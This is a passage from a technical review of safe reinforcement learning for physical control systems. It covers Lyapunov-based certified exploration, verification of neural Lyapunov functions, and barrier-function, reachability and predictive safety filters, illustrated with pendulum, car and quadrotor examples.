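where γ is the maximum information gain, q the number of state variables, N the number of state-action pairs that an ideal explorer with perfect measurements could certify, and C a constant that depends on the noise. (The theorem as printed divides by L_v², but the proof in the appendix multiplies by it. Multiplying makes sense, since a steeper v magnifies errors in the predicted state.) Take two state variables, 10,000 grid states with ten actions each, L_v = 1, ε = 0.1 and a noise level of 0.1. Even if β²γ were only 1, the formula would require about 35 million measurements. This is an upper limit on what the agent needs, and a practical run may do much better, but nobody could use it to plan an experiment.

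The exploration guarantee also applies only to an idealised algorithm that, in each round, finds the policy with the largest certifiable region. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that this optimisation is intractable in general. Their practical version keeps the safety check but gives up the exploration guarantee.

### Fifty measurements on a pendulum

The team tested the practical version on a simulated inverted pendulum. As in 2016, the designer's model was linear, with too low a mass and no friction. The starting policy was optimal for this model, so it pushed too weakly for the simulated pendulum and stabilised it only within a small region. The agent replaced this policy with a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each.

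The network was trained to keep two quantities low. The first was a cost that rose with the pendulum's distance from upright and with the motor's effort. The second was w(x, π(x)) − v(x) + M, the amount by which a state fails the safety check. Because M increases with L_π, training also discouraged policies that react too sharply to small changes in the state. These penalties encourage safety, but the guarantee comes from checking the grid afterwards. If the certified region has shrunk, the agent can go back to its previous policy.

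After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown well beyond the starting one and still lay inside the true region of attraction. The new policy also controlled the pendulum much better than the starting one, and the pendulum never fell.

The team needed so few measurements partly because they departed from the theorem. They set β to 2, which gave up the joint guarantee described earlier. They also replaced the overall Lipschitz constant of v with local ones, which are smaller in most places and don't compromise safety if they are correct. Finally, they limited exploratory actions to those close to the current policy, since data about very different actions would seldom help enlarge the region.

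The theory assumes a Lyapunov function is given. The experiment used the current policy's discounted value function as the Lyapunov function, which may be a poor choice for the reasons given earlier.

### The reviewers' doubts

NIPS published divided reviews of Berkenkamp and colleagues' paper. One reviewer welcomed a first attempt at an important problem but did not expect the algorithm to be very useful "in application exactly as it is presented". The reviewer wrote that many real systems are safe until someone pushes a particular button, a danger that a smooth Lyapunov function represents badly. The experiment also used the Lyapunov function to measure both cost and risk, which makes it hard to describe tasks where the best states lie close to dangerous ones. A racing driver, for instance, gains time by driving near the edge of the track.

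Berkenkamp's doctoral thesis, *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), partly answers this objection by adding state constraints, which limit the certified level set to allowed states.

All three reviewers noted that the test was simple, and one recommended rejecting the paper partly for this reason. Another supported the paper but found Theorem 4 unclear and asked what n\* was for. As printed, the theorem appears to guarantee full exploration after every round, whereas the 2016 paper states plainly that full exploration happens after n\* measurements.

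### A grid in six dimensions

The supportive reviewer also complained that the paper understated how much computation the grid requires. With 100 cells per axis, a pendulum with two state variables needs 10⁴ cells. A system with six state variables, such as the position and velocity of an object in three dimensions, needs 10¹². At a million checks per second, checking them all once would take more than 11 days, and the program must repeat this for each new policy.

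In practice, 100 cells may be too few. The code for the 2016 pendulum, preserved in notebook.community's *inverted pendulum*, uses 500 grid points per axis, or 250,000 in total. According to its comments, the grid must be this fine because the theoretical Lipschitz constant is cautious. At that resolution, six state variables would need about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ points.

Berkenkamp and colleagues reply that the agent doesn't need to update its policy in real time, because it can safely run any certified policy for as long as the calculation takes. This makes slow calculations acceptable for the pendulum, but it doesn't help when the grid is too large for any computer to process. They suggest using a finer grid only where the check is close to failing. That would reduce the number of cells, but it could still grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

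### Getting to the right state

Choosing the most uncertain state is useful only if the agent can get there. Another reviewer objected that an agent in a reinforcement learning problem cannot just "sample" states and actions, and may have to plan several steps ahead. In the algorithm, the agent is supposed to reach the chosen state by following its policy, but that policy leads to the goal.

This can be a serious problem in the cubic system. If θ = 0.1 and the agent starts at the goal and pushes outwards with the full 0.02 at every step, the system approaches 0.21 and gets no further. A measurement there leaves an error of up to 0.68 in θ, more than the whole range the agent started with. To make the measurements at 0.5 and 0.8, somebody would have to place the system there by hand.

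notebook.community's code does the equivalent in simulation. At each round it selects the most uncertain state and calculates the true dynamics there directly, without moving the pendulum to that state. The 2016 paper had assumed a separate method for driving the system to any chosen state without leaving the region. In his thesis, Berkenkamp calls the exploration scheme "idealized" and acknowledges that it assumes the agent can reach every state in the certified region.

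*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) makes the objection more strongly, stating that the 2017 method relies on "manual resets of the system at each timestep". This is a fair criticism of the exploration guarantee, which can fail if the agent cannot reach the states it needs to measure. But the safety guarantee does not depend on resets. An agent that measures only states it can reach stays in its certified region, though the region may stop growing.

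If an experimenter can choose the starting state, it makes sense to include that choice in the problem. *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (2023) chooses the start of each new trajectory so that every system consistent with the data stays in a safe region for T steps. For linear systems with n state variables and one-step trajectories, its algorithm either recovers the true dynamics from at most n trajectories or proves that safe learning is impossible. With two-step trajectories, about half as many are usually enough. These results are much stronger than a Gaussian process allows, but they require the designer to know that the system is linear.

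### What later methods changed

*The Lyapunov Neural Network* (2018) removes the need to supply a Lyapunov function in advance. It trains a neural network to serve as v and adapts it to the system's region of attraction, again on a simulated pendulum. A v that fits this region more closely lets the agent certify more states.

Other successors replace the grid with predictions along a planned path. Berkenkamp (2018) presented this approach in a talk. It uses *model predictive control*, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the beginning of the plan and then plans again. At each step, the agent predicts a region that contains the true state with high probability. It explores only if it also has a safety trajectory, a planned route back to a region already known to be safe.

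The thesis explains how to check such a plan. Each predicted region is an ellipsoid with a centre p and a matrix Q that describes its shape. Every state in the ellipsoid meets a limit of the form aᵀx ≤ b if

aᵀp + √(aᵀQa) ≤ b

If the limit is 30 degrees, a predicted angle of 20 degrees with an uncertainty of 6 degrees passes the check, because their sum is 26. With six state variables, each ellipsoid takes only 27 numbers to describe, whereas the grid had 10¹² cells. But each ellipsoid has to contain every state that could follow from those in the previous one, so the uncertainty can build up over a long plan until no route back passes the check.

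Planning along a path also addresses the problem of reaching informative states, because the agent considers only places it can drive to. Wendl and colleagues point out that most of these methods have no guarantee of finding the best policy. Their algorithm, SOOPER, has this guarantee. It needs no grid, and it resets at the start of each episode rather than at every step. Its proofs still assume a safe starting policy, known Lipschitz constants and a known bound B on the norm of the dynamics.

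## Neural networks as Lyapunov functions and how they are checked

A Lyapunov function whose level sets have the wrong shape certifies only part of the true region of attraction. Researchers have trained neural networks to serve as v because a network's level sets can take almost any shape. Training does not prove that v decreases everywhere it should, so these methods also need a way to check that it does.

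### The cost of a wrong shape

Two independent copies of the cubic system from earlier, x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.1x(t)³, form a single system with two state variables. This system converges whenever both variables lie between −1 and 1, so its region of attraction is a square. A quadratic v has elliptical level sets, and the largest ellipse that fits into the square is the disc of radius 1, so a quadratic v can certify at most 79% of the region. With six copies the limit is 8%, and with eight it is 1.6%. The function max(|x₁|, |x₂|, …) has square level sets and can certify practically the whole region.

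The right function is easy to guess in this example, but for a robot it usually isn't, so a training algorithm has to find the function's shape.

### A network that is positive by construction

In *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause define v as the sum of the squared outputs of a network φ:

v(x) = φ(x)ᵀ φ(x)

The function v can't be negative, but it must also be zero only at the goal, and an ordinary network can violate that. For instance, a layer that receives x₁ and x₂ and outputs only x₁ − x₂ gives zero wherever the two are equal. The team therefore makes each layer at least as wide as the one before it. The top block of each weight matrix has the form GᵀG + εI, which is always invertible, and the activation functions, such as tanh, are zero only at zero. As a result, a nonzero state produces a nonzero output whatever values training gives to G.

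Training has to make v fall along the system's path. The team treats this as a classification problem, in which the network classifies a state as safe if v(x) ≤ 1. Each sampled state has a label y, which is 1 if the state belongs to the region of attraction and −1 if it does not. The loss for a state with y = 1 is

max(0, v(x) − 1) + 1000 max(0, v(f(x, π(x))) − v(x))

For an unsafe state, the loss is only max(0, 1 − v(x)), because v is allowed to rise there. In practice, the team divides the second term by v(x), which gives more weight to states near the goal.

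Nobody knows the correct labels in advance, so the algorithm works outwards from what it has already certified:

1. Find the largest level set V(c) on which v falls, using the grid check with its Lipschitz margin.
2. Sample states from a somewhat larger level set and simulate each of them for a fixed number of steps.
3. Label a state safe if it starts or ends in V(c), and unsafe otherwise.
4. Train the network on these labels and return to step 1.

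A state that reaches V(c) is guaranteed to converge, so the safe labels are correct. An unsafe label may be wrong if the state would have reached V(c) given more time. The certified set can shrink after an update, often because v no longer decreases near the goal, but step 1 ensures that the algorithm never certifies an unsafe state.

Richards and colleagues tested this on a simulated inverted pendulum with limited torque and a fixed linear policy. The network had three layers of 64 units. After 18 rounds of ten training steps each, its certified set covered most of the true region of attraction, and more of it than the sets certified with a quadratic function from the linear model or a degree-six polynomial from sum-of-squares programming. The sum-of-squares method can't represent a torque limit, so the team had computed the polynomial for a pendulum with unlimited torque. This put it at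 a disadvantage, so the comparison is weak evidence of how polynomials perform on systems that suit them.

Step 2 would be dangerous on a real machine because it starts the system outside the certified set to find which states fail. The team suggests using the mean prediction of a learned Gaussian process model instead.

### Proposing a function and searching for a counterexample

A grid becomes too large with more than a few state variables. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, replace it with a program that searches for counterexamples. Their method works in continuous time and trains the controller along with the Lyapunov function V. A *learner* adjusts both to reduce the *Lyapunov risk*:

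average over sampled states of [ max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, V̇(x)) ] + V(0)²

where V̇ is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. The controller starts as the standard linear one for the linearised system, because the learner seldom finds a good controller from a random start.

A risk of zero proves nothing by itself. It covers only the sampled states, and a function that is zero everywhere also has zero risk. A second program, the *falsifier*, therefore looks for any state in the chosen region with

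|x|² ≥ ε and ( V(x) ≤ 0 or V̇(x) ≥ 0 )

If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its data and trains again. If no such state exists, the loop ends.

The falsifier uses dReal, an SMT solver (a program that decides whether any values satisfy a logical formula). dReal's answer is reliable when it reports no solution, but a state it reports as a solution may satisfy only a slightly loosened version of the formula. Such a false alarm only adds an unnecessary training example.

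Chang and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a pendulum, a vehicle following a path, a hovering fan-driven aircraft and a two-link balancing robot. They report regions of attraction 300% to 600% larger than those of the linear controllers. Training took 430 iterations for the pendulum and 4,000 for the robot. In every case, the falsifier's searches took less than 8% as long as the learning.

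For the aircraft and the two-link robot, the team slightly relaxed the conditions to avoid numerical problems in dReal. The pendulum was also easier than the one described earlier. Its motor could produce about eight times the torque needed to hold the rod horizontal, according to *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024). The paper adds that the team's method struggled beyond two state variables and that users had reported errors and trouble reproducing the results.

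In the pendulum comparison, Chang and colleagues report that the function found by sum-of-squares programming passed dReal's complete check, but they also show simulated trajectories leaving its region. A system can't leave a level set on which the check has succeeded, so either one of these results is wrong or they refer to different regions.

### What a complete check proves

Suppose v rises only in a small pocket, one tenth as wide as the tested region in each direction. With six state variables, the pocket takes up one millionth of the region's volume, and 100,000 random test states would have a 90% chance of missing it. A complete checker would find the pocket because it accounts for every state in the region. The grid check of Richards and colleagues is also complete if the Lipschitz constant in its margin is correct.

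Even a complete check covers only states where |x|² ≥ ε. This leaves out a ball around the goal, where V and V̇ are too close to zero for reliable arithmetic. For the pendulum, ε was 0.04, so the ball has a radius of 0.2 and includes angles of up to 11 degrees. The check shows that the pendulum returns close to upright, but not that it settles there. Proving that it settles requires a separate argument for the ball, perhaps from the linear model.

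The proof also depends on the checker's code being correct. Yang, Dai and colleagues found that an earlier team's program had skipped part of the region when it verified a controller for a simulated vertical take-off aircraft. After they corrected the program, the earlier team's method no longer produced a verified controller for the aircraft.

### Bounding a whole box at once

Several recent projects use a verifier called α,β-CROWN, which *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains in detail. The verifier takes a box of states and calculates a guaranteed lower bound on the drop in v. If the bound is positive, every state in the box passes. Otherwise, the verifier cuts the box into smaller ones and repeats the calculation on each.

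The quality of the bounds decides how many boxes it needs. Take the single cubic system with v(x) = |x|, and consider the states from 0.2 to 0.9. The drop in v is

x − (0.9x + 0.1x³)

A crude bound subtracts the largest next state, 0.883, from the smallest current state, 0.2. The result, −0.68, proves nothing, because the two numbers come from different values of x, 0.9 and 0.2. With such bounds, the program would have to cut the interval into at least 24 pieces.

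α,β-CROWN instead encloses each curved part of the formula between straight lines and keeps x as a variable. Between 0.2 and 0.9, x³ lies below the line 1.03x − 0.198, so the drop is at least

0.1x − 0.1(1.03x − 0.198) = 0.0198 − 0.003x

This is never less than 0.0171, so a single box is enough. For a neural network, the program applies the same idea to every operation in every layer. The bounds are looser, so the program has to do more splitting, but a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

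Li and colleagues argue that older tools scale poorly because they make little use of such hardware. Some of these tools also work only for certain types of system. Mixed-integer solvers, for example, need piecewise linear functions.

### From two dimensions to eight

Yang, Dai and colleagues changed both the condition to be checked and the training. Earlier methods required v to fall throughout a chosen box and then certified the largest level set inside it. The new condition requires each state in the box to meet one of two descriptions:

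- v(x) is at least ρ, so the state lies outside the region to be certified;
- v falls by at least a fraction κ in the next step, and the next state is still in the box.

The network no longer has to satisfy the decrease condition at states from which the system may be unable to recover. The certified region can also extend to the edges of the box. If the system moves 10% closer to the goal at each step and v is the squared distance, the new rule certifies all of a square box, while the old rule certifies only the disc inside it.

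During training, the team searches for counterexamples by following the gradient, which is fast but may miss some. It runs the complete check only after training. This way, the team verified controllers that don't observe the full state. A second network estimates the missing quantities, and the proof has to cover the estimation errors as well as the state. One controller uses six lidar distance readings to steer a simulated quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane. This problem has eight dimensions, four state variables and four errors, and the check took 8.9 hours.

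*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the verifier's bounds during training. Each training example is a box of states, and the loss is an upper bound on how badly any state in the box could violate the condition. If a box still fails, the program splits it in two. The network could satisfy the condition trivially by making v so large that the certified region is almost empty, so the loss also includes a term that penalises small regions.

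By the end of training, at least 94% of the boxes pass without further splitting. α,β-CROWN then starts from these boxes and checks the rest. The table compares the results. The shares are calculated from the region volumes and box sizes that Shi and colleagues report.

| System | Dimensions | Training on counterexamples: checking time, share of box certified | Training on bounds: checking time, share of box certified |
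|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 25 s, 33% | 2.2 s, 80% |
| Pendulum, only the angle observed | 4 | 94 s, 27% | 5.3 s, 52% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h, 0.06% | 49 s, 1% |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 8.9 h, 0.0007% | 0.8 h, 0.1% |

The shares fall steeply with dimension, but this exaggerates how much narrower the regions become. A region with 0.1% of the volume of an eight-dimensional box can still be more than 40% as wide as the box in every direction. Likewise, the 164-fold increase in certified volume for the lidar quadrotor makes the region only about 1.9 times as wide.

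For the six-dimensional quadrotor, α,β-CROWN examined 154 million boxes, far fewer than the 10¹² cells of the uniform grid described earlier. The lidar quadrotor still needed 2.7 billion boxes, and its check timed out after 12 hours when the verifier could not start from the training boxes. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they have considered only low-dimensional systems and that the method might fail entirely on a larger one.

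*Hyperlyve* (2026) presents an alternative to α,β-CROWN that divides the state space along hyperplanes. It verified a network of 80 neurons in 1,519 seconds, while α,β-CROWN timed out. However, 80 neurons is still a small network, and the new verifier's developers ran the comparison. *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025) requires the certified region to avoid forbidden states as well as lead to the goal. It used dReal to verify quadratic functions and α,β-CROWN to verify neural ones. SMT solvers such as dReal also remain useful when there are few state variables. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), dReal verified a controller for a system with three state variables, in which a magnet holds an iron ball in the air.

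Most of these methods train a controller to be easy to certify. Long and colleagues instead start with policies already trained by standard reinforcement learning algorithms. They train a network to correct each policy's discounted value function and apply the averaged condition described earlier. They learn the weights in the average together with the correction, and the weights can differ from state to state.

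### Learning a Lyapunov function beside the policy

Another group of methods uses no equations of motion. The agent learns a Lyapunov function from its own experience while it learns the policy, and the function influences the policy's training. However, a Lyapunov function is specific to one policy. *Off-policy* methods reuse data from older policies, but these data show where the older policies led, which may differ from where the current one would lead. *On-policy* methods avoid this problem by using only data from the current policy, but they need many more trials.

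Gill and Constantinescu (2025), in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, make old data usable by letting the function L depend on the action as well as the state. Suppose the agent once took action u in state x and arrived at x′ after a time Δt. The rate of change is then

ΔL = ( L(x′, π(x′)) − L(x, u) ) / Δt

The old action appears only where the agent really took it, and the current policy π supplies the action at x′. The network for L minimises the average over the stored data of

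max(0, −L(x, u)) + max(0, ΔL + μ)

plus the square of L at the goal. The constant μ sets a minimum rate of decrease, which excludes the function that is zero everywhere. The policy's own loss includes a penalty whenever ΔL is above −μ.

They added this to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy algorithm, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard on-policy one. On a simulated pendulum, with 100,000 training steps and ten random seeds, the modified SAC reached the highest reward in the fewest steps. Along test trajectories, its Lyapunov function violated the decrease condition less often than those of two earlier methods, but still violated it at some states. On a simulated quadrotor with 13 state variables, the modified PPO learned to follow a path. It reached about the same reward as an earlier Lyapunov method, but sooner, while ordinary PPO ended with a slightly lower reward.

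This quadrotor has thirteen state variables, more than any complete check above has covered, but Gill and Constantinescu proved nothing about it and write that their work "currently lacks theoretical support". They suggest two ways to certify stability. One is to confirm that the loss without μ has reached zero, but this has the same weakness as a Lyapunov risk of zero. The other is to use a theorem that tolerates a few small violations, but they did not verify its conditions. They tuned the two new constants by hand and ran no trials on real machines.

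### Before the certificate exists

The complete checks described above come after training and cover only the finished policy. Most of these methods also assume known equations of motion, so all the failures during training happen in simulation. For a machine with unknown dynamics, the proofs do not show that the actions the agent would have to take to learn are safe.

Methods that learn a model first still need a safe way to collect data. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues, 2022) trains one network to predict the dynamics and another to provide the controller and its Lyapunov function, which an SMT solver then checks. The guarantee applies to the resulting controller, so if the data come from trials on the machine, something else has to make those trials safe. Gill and Constantinescu's agents need no model, but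 they start with a random policy and learn to avoid rises in L by causing them, so some early attempts on a real quadrotor would end in crashes.

A verified policy can still serve as a backup, with a certified safe set, for an agent that goes on to learn on the real machine. The proof then has to allow for errors in the model, as Berkenkamp and colleagues' grid check does. If v falls by at least a fraction κ per step in the model, it also falls on the real machine as long as the error in the predicted next state is less than κ v(x)/L_v, where L_v is again the Lipschitz constant of v. With κ = 0.1 and L_v = 5, the error must be less than 0.02 where v is 1. Richards and colleagues propose using their network in Berkenkamp and colleagues' algorithm but did not test the combination.

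Each new policy would also need a new certificate. For the six-dimensional quadrotor, Shi and colleagues used exact equations and needed 1.5 hours for training and 49 seconds for checking. An agent would have to wait that long before it could act on what it had learned.

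## Filters that override unsafe actions

A *safety filter* removes the need to certify each new policy, because it protects the system whatever policy proposes the actions. At each step, the learner proposes an action u_p. The filter lets it through if the system can still be kept safe afterwards, and otherwise replaces it, usually with the nearest action that meets the same test:

minimise |u − u_p| over all actions u after which safety can still be kept

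The proposed actions can come from any learning algorithm or from a person. In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) suggest that a filter could supervise a student driver. They also argue that a filter is generally easier to design than a good policy, because it only has to keep the system safe, not perform the task well.

The hard part is deciding whether the system can still be kept safe, because breaking a limit can become unavoidable well before it happens, as with the gas turbine described earlier. Suppose a car is 1 metre from a wall and moving towards it at 2 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by at most 1 m/s each second. It needs 2 metres to stop, so it will hit the wall even with full braking. Filters differ mainly in how they detect such situations early enough to prevent them.

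### Barrier functions

A *control barrier function* h assigns each state a number that is at least 0 if the state is safe and negative if it is not. Unlike a Lyapunov function, it doesn't require the system to settle anywhere. It only limits how fast the system may approach the edge of the safe set:

dh/dt ≥ −α h(x)

where α is a positive number called the gain. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. At the edge, where h = 0, it may not fall at all, so a system that starts inside the set never leaves. (Some authors, including Kushwaha and Biron, reverse the signs, so that safe states have h ≤ 0.)

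Suppose a robot moves along a line with a wall at x = 1, and its action is its speed, so dx/dt = u. Let h = 1 − x, the distance to the wall. Then dh/dt = −u, and with a gain of 2 the condition becomes

u ≤ 2(1 − x)

At x = 0.8 the limit is 0.4. If the learner proposes a speed of 1.0, the filter cuts it to 0.4. If a disturbance can add up to 0.1 to the robot's speed, the filter must allow for the worst case, so it cuts the proposal to 0.3. If the learner always pushes towards the wall, the robot slows as it approaches and, without a disturbance, never reaches it. A gain of 10 would let the proposal of 1.0 through at x = 0.8 and start to limit it only at x = 0.9.

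The action enters the equation of motion linearly, as forces and torques usually do, so the filter only has to solve a *quadratic program*. This means minimising a squared distance subject to linear limits, which computers can do quickly enough to repeat at every step.

The car needs a different h. Its action is acceleration, so the distance to the wall shrinks at a rate that the brakes can't change instantly. A suitable choice for a car at position x, moving towards the wall at speed v, is

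h = 1 − x − v²/2

which is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. At x = 0.8 and v = 0.5, h is 0.075. With a gain of 2, the filter then requires the car to brake with at least 70% of its maximum force. At h = 0 it requires full braking, which is always possible. Finding a function like this is the designer's main task, and it is harder for a robot with many joints than for a car on a line.

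Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, combined such a filter with two standard learning algorithms, TRPO and DDPG. Their version works in discrete time and requires

h(x(t+1)) ≥ (1 − η) h(x(t))

for some η between 0 and 1. At η = 0, h may never fall. At η = 1, the next state only has to be safe. The designer supplies an approximate model of the dynamics, and a Gaussian process estimates the model's error from data. The filter applies the condition to the worst next state within k standard deviations of the prediction.

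Sometimes no available action meets the condition, for example because the motor is too weak. The program can then violate the condition by an amount ε, with a penalty large enough that this happens only when necessary. If the required violation never exceeds ε, the system stays where h ≥ −ε/η. With ε = 0.01 and η = 0.2, the system can go at most 0.05 past the limit.

Cheng and colleagues state that the system stays in the safe set with probability 1 − δ, and give k = 2 for 95% confidence. But that value covers the model's error at a single state. A guarantee for a whole run would need wider error bars, for the reasons given earlier for Gaussian processes.

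The first test of the filter used a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 1 radian (57 degrees) of upright. The filter's model overstated the pendulum's mass and length by 40% each. While learning, TRPO and DDPG repeatedly went far beyond the limit without the filter but never crossed it with the filter. The motor could produce more than three times the torque needed to hold the pendulum at 1 radian, so the filter had plenty of torque for corrections.

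In the second test, the learner controlled the fourth of five simulated cars driving in a line and tried to save fuel. The filter enforced a distance of 2 metres between cars, using a crude model of the learner's car and inaccurate models of the neighbouring drivers. Almost all trials without the filter included collisions, even late in training. With the filter, the cars always kept their distance, even when the learner was DDPG, which never found a good driving policy in this test with or without the filter.

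Both tests used an h that was assumed to be valid. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that such functions are hard to compute and that, with an invalid one, the system may reach states from which it cannot stay safe.

### Safety as a game

*Reachability analysis* calculates the safe set from the dynamics, so the designer doesn't have to guess a function. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, describe it as a game in which one player chooses actions to keep the system safe and the other chooses the disturbance, within stated bounds, to make it fail.

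Let l(x) be a safety margin that is negative at forbidden states, such as a drone's height above the floor. The value of the game, V(x), is the lowest margin the system will ever reach from x if both players play perfectly. In discrete time, the calculation starts with V = l and repeats this update for every state until nothing changes:

V(x) ← min { l(x), max over u of min over d of V(next state) }

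The safe set consists of the states where V is at least 0. From any other state, some disturbance within the bounds can force a failure. Fisac and colleagues solve the continuous-time version, called the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation, on a grid.

For the car, this calculation yields the stopping distance without anyone having to specify it. At position 0.8, the highest safe speed is √(2 × 1 × 0.2), or about 0.63. If a disturbance can reduce the braking by 0.1, that speed drops to 0.6.

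The learner may take any action while V is positive. At the edge of that region, the filter overrides the learner with the action that raises V fastest under the worst disturbance. A smaller correction would be enough if the disturbance bounds were right, but Fisac and colleagues prefer the stronger action because the bounds may be wrong.

They deal with wrong bounds in two ways. A Gaussian process learns the disturbance from flight data, and the program periodically uses it to recalculate the bounds and the safe set. Between updates, the filter checks whether new measurements still agree with the current bounds. Suppose the bounds at some state cover 95% of the model's probability, and new data shift the estimate by 1.5 standard deviations without changing its spread. The old bounds now cover only about 68%. If coverage drops below a chosen threshold, the filter takes over, even in the middle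 of the safe set.

This check gives only a local guarantee, that V is unlikely to fall at the current state. Fisac and colleagues also prove a stronger result. If the bounds hold along one surface of constant V between the system and danger, the safe policy prevents the system from crossing that surface, even if the bounds are wrong elsewhere. Calculating the probability that such a surface exists requires the joint probability of many correlated values. Existing numerical methods could handle only about 25 values efficiently, so the team used the local check in its experiments.

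### Three flights

Fisac and colleagues tested the filter on real quadrotors in a room with a motion-capture system. The learner controlled only vertical flight, and a separate on-board controller kept the quadrotor level and in place. The filter's model therefore had two state variables, height and vertical speed. The quadrotor had to stay between the floor and the 2.8-metre ceiling.

In the first flight, the learner started in mid-air with all its parameters at zero, so it first let the drone fall. Near the floor the filter commanded full thrust, which stopped the fall and left the drone hovering just above the ground. The filter kept intervening until, after about 40 seconds, the learner got the drone to climb. By 60 seconds the drone was roughly following its target, which alternated between heights of 1.5 and 0.1 metres, and the filter intervened only during fast descents. For this flight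 the team used fixed, conservative disturbance bounds of 1.5 m/s² in either direction.

In the second flight, the program also learned the bounds. The first update used only 10 seconds of data and produced a safe set that was too large. The measured disturbances soon came close to the new bounds, and the filter repeatedly kept the drone away from the ground. The next update used 20 seconds of data and produced a safe set larger than the initial one but smaller than the previous one, and these interventions stopped. The drone eventually flew safely in states that the initial safe set had excluded.

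For the third flight, the team used a lighter drone and switched on a fan that the model did not include. With the check on new measurements, the filter detected the mismatch and kept the drone out of the airflow. Without the check, the drone hit the ground several times under the same safe set and safe policy. The guarantee calculated in advance no longer held once conditions changed, but the local check prevented the crashes even though its theoretical support is weaker.

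Each new safe set took about two seconds to compute, and afterwards the filter only had to look up values in a table. But like Berkenkamp and colleagues' grid, the table becomes too large when the system has many state variables. A full model of a quadrotor's motion has twelve, so 100 grid points per axis would mean 10²⁴ entries. Fisac and colleagues point to methods that split a large system into weakly connected parts, but their own experiments did not need them.

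### Planning a way back

A *predictive safety filter* plans a way back to safety at each step instead of using the table. The path-planning methods described earlier also do this, but the filter can check actions proposed by any learner. It allows an action if it can find a plan that starts with that action, respects all the limits and ends after N steps in a known set, where a backup policy keeps the system safe.

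Suppose the car is at 0.8 with a speed of 0.5, the predictive filter checks it every tenth of a second, and the known set consists of standing still anywhere before the wall. If the learner proposes full acceleration, the car will be at 0.855 with a speed of 0.6 by the next check. It will then need 0.18 to stop, so it could not stop before the wall. The filter therefore reduces the acceleration to about 40% of the maximum, which leaves the car just enough distance to stop. The barrier filter with a gain of 2 would already have required hard braking here, because it makes the car approach the edge gradually. The predictive filter is less restrictive, but it leaves no room for a late reaction.

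If the model is exact, the system never breaks a limit, because the filter keeps its last successful plan. If the filter finds a plan at one step but can't find a full-length plan at the next, the rest of the old plan still leads to the known set, so a shorter plan exists. The filter continues with shorter and shorter plans until it finds a full one again or reaches the known set, where the backup policy takes over.

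With an inexact model, the filter has to allow for prediction errors, which build up along the plan. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, calculate a limit on this growth. With one state variable, if the region that contains the true state with high probability extends a distance w on either side of the plan, the next one extends at most

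a w + β s + L w + ½ C w²

Here, a is the slope of the known model, β s is the error range of the Gaussian process, L is the Lipschitz constant of the unknown part, and C is a bound on how fast the known model's slope changes. With a = 1, β s = 0.01, L = 0.2 and C = 0, the region extends 0.26 after ten steps and 1.87 after twenty.

Wabersich and Zeilinger object that such Lipschitz estimates can be "prohibitively large". Their filter relies instead on the system's ability to correct deviations as it goes. If corrections shrink the deviation by 10% per step and each step adds at most 0.01, the deviation never exceeds 0.1, however long the plan. The filter reserves room for these corrections by tightening the limits on later steps. At step i of a plan, it scales each limit by 1 − εᵢ, where

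εᵢ = ε (1 − rⁱ) / (1 − r)

and r is the share of a deviation that remains after one step of correction.

They tested this on a simulated pendulum that had to learn to swing from hanging to upright (180 degrees) without passing 185 degrees. At first, the model had data only from near the hanging position. They used 20-step plans with ε = 0.02 and r of about 0.995, so the limits shrank to 62% of their original size by the last step of each plan. The pendulum reached the top after eight attempts, or 30 seconds, without breaking a limit. The same learner without the filter broke the limits.

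They prove that for any tightening ε, the filter is safe with the chosen probability if the model error is small enough, but they give no formula for how small. They propose finding the value by simulation, and chose the pendulum settings that way. The theorem therefore shows that suitable settings exist, but the evidence that the pendulum settings were safe comes from simulation.

A predictive filter can also fail suddenly. If the car needs its full stopping distance and a gust pushes it slightly forward, every plan ends beyond the wall and the filter has no solution. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) add a second optimisation that always has a solution because it allows plans to exceed the limits. It chooses the plan that exceeds them least, and they prove that the system then returns to states where the original filter works. The smallest achievable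 violation acts as a barrier function, which the computer calculates by planning. This method helps when a system can cross a limit and come back, as a car can with a lane marking, but it can't undo a collision with a wall.

Some filters simulate a fixed backup policy instead of searching for a plan. The filter predicts the state after the proposed action, runs the backup policy from there in the model, and allows the action if the run ends safely. This takes less computation than searching, but the result depends on how good the backup policy is. If the car's backup policy brakes with only half its maximum force, the highest speed the filter allows at position 0.8 is 0.45 instead of 0.63. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a review comparing three such filters: backup CBF, model predictive shielding and gatekeeper.

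### Shields for finite models

Some safety rules concern the order of events, and *temporal logic* is a formal language for writing them. Suppose a furnace has temperature levels from 0 to 10, and level 10 ruins its contents. Each step with the burner on raises the temperature by one or two levels, and each step with it off lowers it by one or leaves it unchanged. Once lit, the burner must stay on for at least three steps.

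A *shield* is a filter that a program builds automatically from such rules and a finite model of the system. The program first adds to the state whatever the rules need to remember, in this case how many more steps the burner has to stay on. It then works backwards from the forbidden states:

1. With one compulsory step left, level 8 is already unsafe, because the temperature may rise by two.
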